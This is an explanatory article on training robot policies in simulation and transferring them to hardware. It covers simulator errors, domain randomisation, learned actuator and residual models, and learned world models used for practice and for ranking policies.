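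A simulator usually makes the same mistake in the same situation, so a policy can learn to trigger it. Sims found this when he tried to evolve swimming creatures. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. This worked well for ordinary movements, but errors accumulated in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

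A simulated mass on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. If the mass oscillates at ω radians per second and each time step lasts h seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. With 0.01-second steps, a mass that oscillates once a second gains 48% in energy each second. If it oscillates five times a second, its energy grows more than 10,000-fold each second.

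Later experiments with soft robots had a similar problem. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their undersides sank into the ground between steps. The corrective force the simulator used to push them out made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Overlapping objects remain a problem. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of contact errors in simulated robot tests, cites a section of NVIDIA's guide to its PhysX physics engine headed "Overlapping objects explode".

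Researchers can repair each flaw as they find it, but others may remain. In one project, physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to rule this out, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Such anecdotes show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because researchers remember and report the surprising cases.

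Reinforcement learning can also turn a simulator's errors into errors in the learned behaviour. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies trained in some simulators that had been learned from recordings almost never fell in those simulators, but fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics engine.

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues studied how noise in the simulator affects such failures. They simulated Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, and fitted the simulator's equations to measurements from the real robot. They then evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot with no noise, the measured amount of noise, and double that amount. For each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and moving towards a lamp, they ran evolution five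 times at each noise level and tested the resulting controllers on the real robot. The table gives the average marks out of 10 for how well the controllers behaved in simulation and how closely their behaviour on the real robot matched it.

| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality in simulation | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality in simulation | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
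| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured level of noise gave the best results on both tasks. The averages are weak evidence because each covers only five runs, which the researchers scored by judgement. The individual failures are more informative. Without noise, one controller travelled round the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it strayed from this circuit and hit obstacles on one side, where the controller did not respond to them.

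In a simulation with double noise, a controller approached the lamp almost perfectly, but it was useless on the real robot. The controller drove forward only when two sensors gave strong enough readings at once. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too weak, but the simulated noise occasionally pushed both high enough. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and made very slow progress. Adding noise is therefore not always safe, because a policy can come to depend on it. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's other settings as well.

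None of Jakobi and colleagues' controllers behaved completely differently on the real Khepera robot than in simulation, so Brooks's warning was too strong for this robot. But the Khepera has very accurate motors, and the team acknowledged that it was probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

### The cost of fidelity

Engineers can remove some errors by simulating in more detail, but this takes more computation. In the spring example, making the time steps ten times shorter reduces the energy gained each second from 48% to 4%, but requires ten times as many steps. Methods more sophisticated than Euler's are more accurate at the same step length, but each step needs more computation.

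Simulating contact takes a lot of computation because the program has to find where surfaces touch and calculate forces that affect one another. To run in real time, simulators usually replace detailed shapes with simpler ones, such as spheres, and treat contact as a few points or a set of springs. Soft objects add many more parts that can move separately. A program can represent a three-dimensional object as a grid of points, but halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by eight.

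Extra detail has limited use in chaotic systems, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every second, a thousandth of a millimetre becomes a metre in six seconds. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely delays the metre-sized error by only three seconds. Aljalbout and colleagues give atmospheric turbulence as an example, and note that chaotic behaviour cannot be reproduced even with a perfect model. But training does not always need an exact reproduction. A drone may learn to handle real gusts by practising in many simulated ones, if their strengths and patterns are realistic.

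Beyond some level of detail, practising on the real robot is faster than simulating it. Each of the Khepera obstacle runs involved 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials, which would have taken about 11 hours on the real robot. A workstation simulated the run in about 40 minutes, roughly 17 times faster. A simulator that needed 17 times as much computation would have saved no time on the same workstation. Husbands and Harvey argued in 1992 that simulation would become slower than real time as robots' senses became more complex, unless researchers had highly specialised hardware. Their group at the University of Sussex therefore built a gantry robot on which controllers could evolve in the real world.

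Graphics processors can now simulate thousands of robots at once, so even a slow simulation can provide more practice per hour than one real robot, but the computation costs money. In the laundry example, a $10 real fold taught as much as twenty simulated folds at five cents each. Ignoring the cost of building the simulator, the real robot becomes cheaper once a simulated fold costs more than 50 cents, ten times the original price. If the extra detail made simulated folds more useful, so that five were worth one real fold, simulation would remain cheaper up to $2 a fold.

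Some tasks need little detail. Huang and colleagues use low-fidelity simulations because their robot has to predict outcomes such as whether an object is inside a box, not its exact position. After a failure, they generate many varied scenes that resemble the original, instead of reconstructing it as faithfully as possible.

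## Training robots in simulation and moving them to hardware

A policy can work on a real robot despite errors in the simulator that trained it. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, entirely on rigid simulated ground. Without further training, the real robot crossed mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which the simulator could represent.

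### From simulated copies to a real robot

Training usually starts with many copies of the robot in one simulator. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes training 4,096 simulated ANYmal robots at once on one graphics processor. Each copy acted for 24 steps of 0.02 seconds each, and the program then used all 98,304 steps to update the policy they shared. It repeated this cycle 1,500 times. In under 20 minutes, the copies accumulated about 34 days of walking. Adding more copies helps only up to a point. If the amount of data per update stays fixed, more copies means a shorter stretch of movement from each, and learning suffered when the stretches were much shorter than half a second.

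The reward had nine terms. The main one was exp(−‖v* − v‖²/0.25), where v* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v the actual one, in metres per second. It equals 1 when the two match and 0.37 when they differ by half a metre per second. Other terms penalised bouncing, jerky commands, high torque and collisions. Rudin and colleagues had to adjust the weights before using a policy on the real robot, because some policies dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low.

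Each copy of the robot started on easy ground. If it walked off the edge of its terrain tile, it started on a harder one next time, and if it covered less than half the commanded distance, it went back to an easier one. Step height increased gradually from 5 to 20 centimetres as the tiles got harder.

Lee and colleagues faced a harder learning problem because their policy used no cameras, only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which tracks how the body turns and accelerates. Reinforcement learning with these inputs alone did not produce a walking policy in a reasonable time, so they first trained a *teacher*, a policy that also received information available only in simulation. This included the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any pushes on the body. The teacher learned quickly, but it could not control a real robot because these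 quantities cannot all be measured outside simulation.

The *student* is the policy that goes onto the robot. It receives a recent history of sensor readings and learns to copy the teacher by reducing the loss

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and a are the teacher's and student's actions, and l̄ and l are their internal summaries of the terrain. The second term trains the student to infer, from how its legs have been moving, what the teacher receives directly. During this stage the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher labels every state that the student reaches. This avoids the fast-growing errors of plain imitation.

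The student learned to respond to obstacles it could not see, a reflex nobody had programmed. A front foot normally rises about 13 centimetres. When a 16.8-centimetre step blocked a front foot, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing, by as much as 22.5 centimetres, and cleared the step.

On real ground, the robot averaged 0.45 metres per second over moss and 0.34 through mud, while an established hand-designed controller managed about 0.2 on both and often fell in the forest. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load, although no robot had carried such a load in simulation. In an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

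A robot that cannot sense the ground ahead will walk off a cliff if commanded to. Rudin and colleagues gave their policy a map of the terrain, built from laser scans. On hardware, errors in this map made the robot less stable at high speed, so they limited it to 0.6 metres per second.

*SleepWalking* (2026), which proposes end-to-end training for blind walking, points out that copying a teacher may restrict the student to the information and behaviour that the teacher represents. For example, a teacher that knows where every step is doesn't need to feel for the edge with a foot, so the student never gets an example of this to copy.

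### Correcting the simulator

One way to improve transfer is to make the simulator more accurate. Roboticists call the fitting of a simulator's settings to recorded movements *system identification*. They choose the settings μ that minimise

(1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulated, μ) − sₜ(real)‖²

The offline replay error, as Aljalbout and colleagues call it, is the average squared distance between simulated and real states over T steps of the same commands. The method can correct a wrong parameter in the simulator but can't add a mechanism that the simulator leaves out.

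ANYmal's motors were too complicated for this approach. Each drives its joint through a spring, and several layers of software add delays. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried two simulators. One assumed perfect motors, and the other used the motors' actual control code and measured properties, which they spent more than a week adjusting. With policies trained in either simulator, the real robot could not take a single step without falling.

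They then built a *learned actuator model*, a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque. To train it, they recorded less than four minutes of data while moving the real robot's legs in rhythmic patterns and disturbing the robot by hand. Because the 12 motors are identical, their data could be combined, giving more than a million samples. The network's inputs were the joint's velocity and its distance from the commanded position, both at the current moment and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. On later recordings of the robot running trained policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for the perfect-motor model. They simulated the rest of the robot with ordinary rigid-body equations.

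The team could generate about 250 million simulated steps in four hours on a desktop computer. With the new model, the real ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, close to its simulated 1.58 and above its previous record of 1.2. Another policy, trained to get up after a fall, succeeded from all nine starting positions in the final tests. The training procedure was the same for all three motor models, so a few minutes of real data explain why the robot walked instead of falling immediately.

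A *residual model* learns to correct an existing simulator's errors rather than replacing the simulator. It can correct the state the simulator predicts, or alter the action before the simulator receives it, so that the result matches what the real robot would do. This helps when the simulator omits a mechanism, provided recordings of the real robot show that mechanism's effects.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used real flight data to correct the simulator in which they trained the racing drone Swift. They first trained Swift for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes. They then flew it round the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. About 50 seconds of flight gave them enough data to estimate how the drone's own position readings drifted and how the forces on it differed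 from the simulated ones. They added both corrections, called residual models, to the simulator and trained Swift for another 20 million steps.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its fastest race beat the best human time by about half a second. But its real data came from the track it raced on, and its vision system relied on the surroundings looking the same. Swift had also not learned to recover after a crash, while human pilots could carry on if their drone still worked.

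### Training for many simulators at once

*Domain randomisation* accepts that the simulator is wrong and varies its settings. If J(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with settings μ, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[J(π, μ)], with μ drawn from p

where p is a distribution of settings that the developer chooses. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in their estimates of the robot's mass properties, because the design files omitted cables and electronics. They trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with the masses of its parts varied by up to 15% and their centres of mass by up to two centimetres. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground and pushed each robot every ten seconds. Random pushes can partly stand in for forces that the simulator leaves out.

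Training on too wide a range of simulated conditions produces a cautious policy. Suppose a robot runs round a bend with a radius of one metre, and slips if the square of its speed exceeds 9.8 times the friction coefficient. Its score is its speed, or zero if it slips. The real floor has a coefficient of 0.5, so the robot could run at up to 2.21 metres per second. The table shows the best policy for different training conditions.

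| Friction in training | Can the policy sense friction? | Speed on the real floor | Simulated floors on which it slips | Average score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | No | 2.10 | None | 2.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | No | 1.71 | 25% | 1.29 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | 2.21 | None | 2.14 |

Widening the range makes a policy that cannot sense friction almost a fifth slower on the real floor, and a penalty for slipping would slow it further. A policy trained on the narrow range is faster but slips if the real coefficient is 0.4. A policy that can sense friction avoids this trade-off by choosing a suitable speed for each floor.

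Robots can gain some of this ability by adapting during use. In rapid motor adaptation, a network trained in simulation estimates properties such as friction from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimates to the policy. *PA-LOCO* (2024) describes the method as adjusting to new situations within fractions of a second. The weights stay fixed, and only the estimates change. Lee and colleagues' student handles terrain in much the same way. A policy can learn to respond to a property only if that property varies during training and affects the sensor readings.

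In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI combined this kind of adaptation with very wide randomisation to teach a five-fingered hand to turn the cube's faces. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand had to learn only how to handle the cube. The team began with system identification, giving the real and simulated hands the same commands. The finger joints moved differently, so the team added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand. They also bevelled the edges of the 26 simulated pieces, because perfectly square edges made the cube lock too easily.

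The team then used *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the distribution p as the policy improves. For the hand, training started with a single simulator that used the calibrated settings. Sometimes the program fixed one setting at the edge of its current range, such as the lowest friction, and tested the policy there. The range grew by a fixed amount if the average result was good enough and shrank if it was too poor. The policy had a memory that carried information from one step to the next. Akkaya and colleagues proposed that a network trained on more simulators than it could memorise would have to learn to adjust to whichever one it was in.

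Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, with 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. The real hand, holding a cube with built-in sensors, completed two of ten full scrambles and got at least halfway in six. When cameras had to read the positions of the faces, it completed none. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged about two successful moves per attempt. The best policy averaged about 27, but it had also trained for much longer. In this experiment, a dexterous skill transferred from a very approximate simulator, though not reliably.

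### Humanoids, sport and hands in 2025 and 2026

Similar methods now produce athletic movement in humanoid robots as well as four-legged ones. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) reported a four-legged robot that used the full torque of its motors to climb onto a 0.9-metre platform. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026) reports a two-legged Unitree G1 that climbs obstacles of up to 1.25 metres, nearly its own height. Its teachers learned to reproduce recorded human movements in simulation. A single student then learned to choose and perform those movements using images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth images have a smaller reality gap than colour images.

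*ASAP* (2025) made a G1 imitate athletes' jumps and celebrations. After training the policy in simulation, the team recorded the real robot attempting the movements and trained a residual model to alter the simulated robot's actions so that it moved as the real one had. They then trained the policy again in the corrected simulator. In *HITTER* (2025), a humanoid played table tennis with a person, using motion-capture cameras to track the ball. Their longest rally was 106 shots, which gives little idea of how often the robot misses.

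These humanoids needed no demonstrations from a person operating the robot, but the recorded human movements were still real data. The recordings specified which movements to make, and the robots learned in simulation how to make them without falling.

Training in simulation can also teach a robot to handle objects it has never encountered. *SimToolReal* (2026) trained a robot hand on a wide variety of randomly generated, tool-like shapes. The policy learned to move each shape to a series of target positions, so the researchers did not need to design a reward for every tool. They tested the policy on 12 real tools, in 120 trials across 24 tasks.

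*VIRAL* (2025) combined walking with handling objects. A teacher with access to the exact simulated state trained a student that used colour images, and the student controlled a G1 robot as it walked between tables, picking up and placing objects. It ran for up to 54 cycles without fine-tuning on the real robot. Simulation replaced the human operators but required a lot of computation. Training used up to 64 graphics processors, and often failed with much less computation.

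### Why some skills transfer more readily

Walking and flying robots are relatively easy to simulate because most of what moves is the robot itself. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that the rigid links of their walking robot, ANYmal, turn on high-quality ball bearings, so they behave almost like ideal rigid bodies. Six numbers for the body's position and orientation and 12 for the joints specify the robot's posture. Most of the remaining errors came from the motors, which the team could measure directly. A drone in flight touches nothing solid, and the main simulation errors come from its motors and the air.

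A shirt can move in many more ways than a rigid object. Even a coarse simulation that models the shirt as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers to describe its shape, three coordinates for each point. When the shirt is crumpled, a camera can capture only its outer surface. A cable may twist or stay bent from storage, and a poured liquid can splash, break into drops and rejoin. These materials also vary from one object to the next. An engineer can measure one robot's motors carefully, but a robot that folds laundry has to handle shirts that nobody has measured.

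How much simulation error a robot can tolerate also depends on its task. A walking robot can place its foot a centimetre off target and correct its balance on the next step. A robot inserting a peg may have to fit it into a hole only a tenth of a millimetre wider, and a small error in angle can jam it. Whether the peg slides or sticks depends on friction and on exactly where the surfaces touch, details that fast simulators simplify.

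Lee and colleagues' robot crossed mud after training in simulation on rigid ground, even though mud is as hard to simulate as many of the materials that robots handle. The robot only had to stay upright and keep moving, so the final shape of the mud did not matter. Sinking into mud is also a little like stepping onto ground that is lower than expected, which the robot had done many times in simulation. A robot that folds a shirt, by contrast, has to leave the cloth in a particular state, so an error in simulating the cloth can directly spoil the result.

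Despite these difficulties, robots can learn such tasks in simulation. Chen and colleagues' robots folded real T-shirts after practising with simulated cloth, and Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly among the tasks that have transferred to real arms. Folding a T-shirt is more forgiving than a tight insertion, because a slightly crooked fold is still acceptable.

### When direct transfer fails

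If a policy fails on hardware, a developer can continue training it there. Fine-tuning on the real robot can address any kind of simulator error, because the training data comes from the actual results of the robot's actions. But it is slow, wears out parts, and often needs a person to reset the scene after each attempt.

A robot may be able to learn a simple skill through real practice alone, without a simulator. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a small four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. Walking suits this approach because even a clumsy movement forward earns some reward. If a task gives a reward only on completion, the robot is much less likely to earn any by chance. For example, if success requires the right choice between two actions 20 times in a row, a robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts.

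Even a simulator too inaccurate to produce a working policy can help a robot explore. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using one. The usual method transfers the policy that scores best in simulation and adds small random variations as the robot practises. If that policy learned the wrong solution in simulation, the variations mostly produce versions of the same mistake. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead used the simulator to train a set of exploration policies that together reach as wide a range of situations as possible. The robot runs these policies in the real world, records what happens and what reward it receives, and learns the task from those records.

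With direct transfer, the real practice needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but with exploration policies it grows only polynomially. For a task with 20 choices, this is the difference between something like 2²⁰ attempts and a fixed power of 20. The proof assumes that a limited number of features determine how the world changes. It also assumes that the simulator is accurate enough for its exploration policies to reach the important situations in reality, which requires less accuracy than finding the best policy. Exploration policies also substantially improved results in tests on a real robot arm.

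The result suggests that simulation can be useful for a skill even when the skill cannot be fully learned there. Training in a simulator may bring a robot only to a low level of performance and still greatly reduce the real practice it needs to improve further.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) developed a related method in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They used the simulator's value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state, to guide the real robot's exploration. The robot could then learn from partial progress instead of waiting for a complete success. On five real manipulation tasks where direct transfer failed, the method needed up to ten times less real data than other fine-tuning methods. The value function can help even if the simulated forces are wrong. For example, the simulated force needed to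 drive a nail may be inaccurate, but the value function can still assign a higher value to holding the hammer above the nail than to leaving it on the table.

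## Simulators learned from recordings of the world

Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor model in ANYmal's simulator with a neural network trained on recordings. A world model is a network that replaces the whole simulator, so nobody has to write equations for cloth or friction.

### From recordings to a simulator

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, built a world model for robot arms. They started with a video generator that had 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on the DROID dataset's 76,000 successful trajectories and about 19,000 failed ones. In each training example, the network received seven past frames, the arm's position in each, and the next 15 actions, which take about a second. It also received the real future frames with random noise mixed in, and had to recover the clean versions. Training reduced the average squared error

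E‖x̂ − x‖²

where x stands for the real future frames and x̂ for the network's reconstruction. The amount of noise varied, and at the highest level almost nothing of the real frames remained. The trained network can therefore start from pure noise and generate a future that fits the past frames and the planned actions.

To use the model as a simulator, Guo and colleagues gave a policy a starting image and an instruction. The policy chose its next movements, the model generated the images that three cameras would have recorded, and the policy used the last of these images to choose again. Twenty rounds gave about 20 seconds of practice without a robot. After the first round, the policy and the model both worked from images the model had generated.

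Errors in one prediction therefore affect the next. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and that each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps, the total error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

which is the growth rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for learned models. If ε is one millimetre, the error after 50 steps stays below a centimetre when L is 0.9, but can exceed a metre when L is 1.1. A ball rolling around a bowl is like the first case, because it settles at the bottom from almost any starting point. Grasping is more like the second, because a gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to the left may miss the handle and leave the cup on the table.

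The model's own images also contain slight flaws that real frames lack, so the network receives inputs unlike its training data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, add a little noise to the past frames to make their network tolerate such flaws. Guo and colleagues include older frames among the inputs, so the network can reuse what a camera recorded when the arm was last in a similar position. Without this memory, the generated videos differed more from the real ones.

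Developers can also keep the runs short, but then the policy practises less of the task. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared imagined runs of 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that the longest produced the best policy.

### Practising inside the model

Dreamer 4, an agent built by Hafner and colleagues, learned to play the videogame Minecraft without access to the game during training. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), earlier Dreamer agents found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play. Dreamer 4 had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing.

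Training had three stages:

1. *Prediction.* The network learned to predict the next frames from past frames and actions.
2. *Imitation.* It learned to copy the players' actions on 20 tasks and to predict the reward for each task.
3. *Practice.* The policy acted inside the model. Each run began at a recorded moment and continued with generated frames, which the learned reward predictor scored. A penalty kept the policy close to the behaviour it had learned by imitation.

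For the imitation stage, Hafner and colleagues gave extra weight to recordings in which players completed a task. They left this extra material out when training the model to predict frames, because it could have made the predictions too optimistic.

They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the actual game, each in a new world. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that learned only by imitation made the pickaxe in 11%, even though it was built on Gemma 3, which had already been trained on a vast amount of text and images. Dreamer 4 also did better after practice than after its own imitation stage, especially on the hardest items. The practice used no new recordings, so the gain came from further computation on the existing ones, much as AlphaZero's came from computation on the rules of chess.

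Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the learned model, such as building a wall. The player could complete 14, compared with five in the best earlier model, Oasis. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model used only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

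Guo and colleagues used Ctrl-World to teach the robot control network π0.5 to follow unfamiliar instructions. They generated 400 simulated attempts at each task, and people selected 25 to 50 that looked successful. Training on these raised the success rate from 38.7% to 83.4%. The robot mainly improved at following instructions, such as picking the right object. Guo and colleagues do not expect Ctrl-World to be accurate enough to improve how well the robot carries out instructions it already follows.

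### Ranking policies before real trials

Testing every version of a policy on hardware is slow, so developers also use world models to decide which versions to test. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data, ran eight versions of a policy inside it for eight seconds at a time, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. On familiar kinds of scenes, the model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

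The team then changed the scenes. For the strongest version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most, a new background less, and distracting toys the least. The Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

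The team also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The real robot did the same when the team staged the scene with props.

Correlations were higher in several later tests. *ProWorld* (2026) compares a new world model with two existing ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests the model HF-WM on policies from a public leaderboard, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) tests a model that uses touch as well as vision. The table gives each model's correlation with real success rates.

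| Source of the test | World model | What the test compared | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | Veo | One policy in different kinds of scene | 0.86 |
| *ProWorld* | ProWorld | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *ProWorld* | Cosmos 3 Nano | The same 12 pairs | 0.67 |
| *ProWorld* | Ctrl-World | The same 12 pairs | 0.33 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | HF-WM | Six policies | 0.983 |
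| *Physical Canvas* | Physical Canvas | Batches of trials, averaged over four tasks | 0.885 |

Teams testing their own models reported the highest figures, and a team testing its competitors' models reported the two lowest. The tests also differ in difficulty. HF-WM received each policy's full action sequence in advance, so a wrong image could not change the policy's next action.

A high correlation can also hide large errors. If three policies actually succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of attempts and a model predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is exactly 1 but every prediction is too high. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a comparable case, with a conventional simulator as the reference. A general video model trained further on the tasks reached a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Those three would matter most to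 a developer choosing which version to release.

A world model can estimate a robot policy's success rate accurately and still be wrong about how the policy fails. In an example from *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but the generated video shows it trying to grasp the basket. Both attempts fail, but the real one suggests a weak grasp and the generated one a misunderstood task. *WorldFailBench* tested seven world models on simulated two-armed tasks. Their estimates of how often policies made each of these two kinds of error were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

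Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world models predicted a smaller change in success than actually occurred. A developer relying on them would overestimate the policy's robustness.

### Rebuilding a real place as a simulation

Developers can also use recordings to reconstruct one particular place. World Labs (2026), which develops 3D world models, described such a system in July. Its engineers record a robot, its cameras, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, and turn the recordings into an interactive scene. They check the scene by running the same sequence of actions in it and on the real robot. They then vary the lighting, clutter, physics and camera positions, train a policy on the variations and run it on the real robot. Roboticists call this approach *real-to-sim-to-real*.

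World Labs reports that policies trained this way routed cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile. In five tasks, the robot ran for an hour without human intervention. World Labs describes this as training with zero real-world data, but that is true only of the policies, because the simulator drew on recordings of the same task, including demonstrations.

The company also used a reconstructed scene to rank policies that pass a cube from one robot arm to the other. Each policy had 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, half of them with the cube in positions outside the training range. World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. However, the real trials can confirm only large differences between policies, because each half has only 50 trials. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the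 difference between their measured success rates is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

This is the developer's own account, with no results from an outside group and no success rates for the hour-long runs. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compares training in a learned world model with training in SIMPLER, a different hand-built simulator modelled on real robot scenes, and reports that SIMPLER prepared policies less well for real use. SIMPLER's makers designed it for testing policies, so the result may not apply to World Labs' system.

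### Policies that exploit the model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found that an agent could learn to cheat inside a learned environment. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scene from the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the probabilities of the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then practised only on these predictions, earning a point for each step it survived, up to 2,100.

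In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The recordings came from random play, so they contained no examples of such deliberate movements, and the network predicted their effects wrongly. The controller also received the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to exploit.

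Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. The table gives average scores after training at each temperature. Random play in the real game scored 210.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

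At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never produced a fireball, so almost any behaviour earned a perfect score. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made the tricks unreliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Moderate noise also worked best for the Khepera robot. The controller that did best in the real game had one of the lowest scores in the learned game, so the right temperature could not be chosen from learned-game scores and had to be found by testing in the real game.

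Current world models produce far more realistic images, but policies can still exploit learned simulators, as the 2026 audit with legged robots showed. A common error in models of robot arms is to show the robot succeeding when it should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video generator that was instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton but showed the robot lifting it. *MiraBench* attributes this error to training data in which most attempts succeed.

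*DreamTrue* (2026) measures such errors using 240 sequences of robot actions whose outcomes were known from a conventional simulator. An existing model's predicted success rates were wrong by 12.9 percentage points on average, partly because it depicted failed grasps as successful. Further training on counterfactual actions, which differ from those in the recordings, reduced the error to 7.1 points.

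A false success does more damage in training than in testing, because the policy learns to repeat the movements that led to it. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model generating a successful grasp where the real attempt failed, which would reward the policy for the wrong movement.

One precaution is to train several models and give less weight to predictions they disagree on. But *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that generative models can be confident even far from their training data, so a measure of uncertainty may miss the worst errors.

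### What the recordings have to contain

Recording more failures deals with the problem more directly. Before *ProWorld* added failure data, the straight line fitted to its results gave a predicted success rate of 26% for a policy that actually succeeded 10% of the time. With the added data, the prediction fell to 19%, still almost double the real rate.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, had a robot collect varied recordings by itself. A model that processes images and text proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as stacking an object, and a general-purpose policy attempted them. Small changes in the wording of the tasks made the policy behave differently, which produced slips, collisions and missed grasps. The system could run unattended for up to eight hours.

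The researchers then compared world models trained on six hours of this play with models trained on six hours of human demonstrations. On a measure of visual error, play reduced the score for missed grasps from 0.080 to 0.066. For successful attempts, the scores were almost the same, at 0.082 and 0.084. Play therefore helped mostly in situations that competent demonstrators avoid. Practice in a model trained on play data raised a policy's real-world success rate by up to 65%.

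World models can also apply what they learn about actions in one setting to another that they have seen only on video. Minecraft has three separate worlds: the Overworld, the Nether and the End. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on videos of all three but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld. They then measured how well it predicted the results of actions in the other two. On two measures of image accuracy, it closed 76% and 80% of the gap between a model trained without any actions and one trained with all of them. When they left out the Nether videos altogether, the model generated poor images of the Nether because it had no evidence of what the Nether looked like.

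This narrows the claim that some skills require real data. By the data-processing inequality, generated episodes cannot contain more information about the world than the recordings and other knowledge that went into the model. But the recordings do not have to show the task or a skilled demonstrator, and most do not have to include actions. Hafner and colleagues' model closed at least 85% of the gap on both measures with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of Minecraft video. Ordinary video could therefore supply much of what a world model needs.

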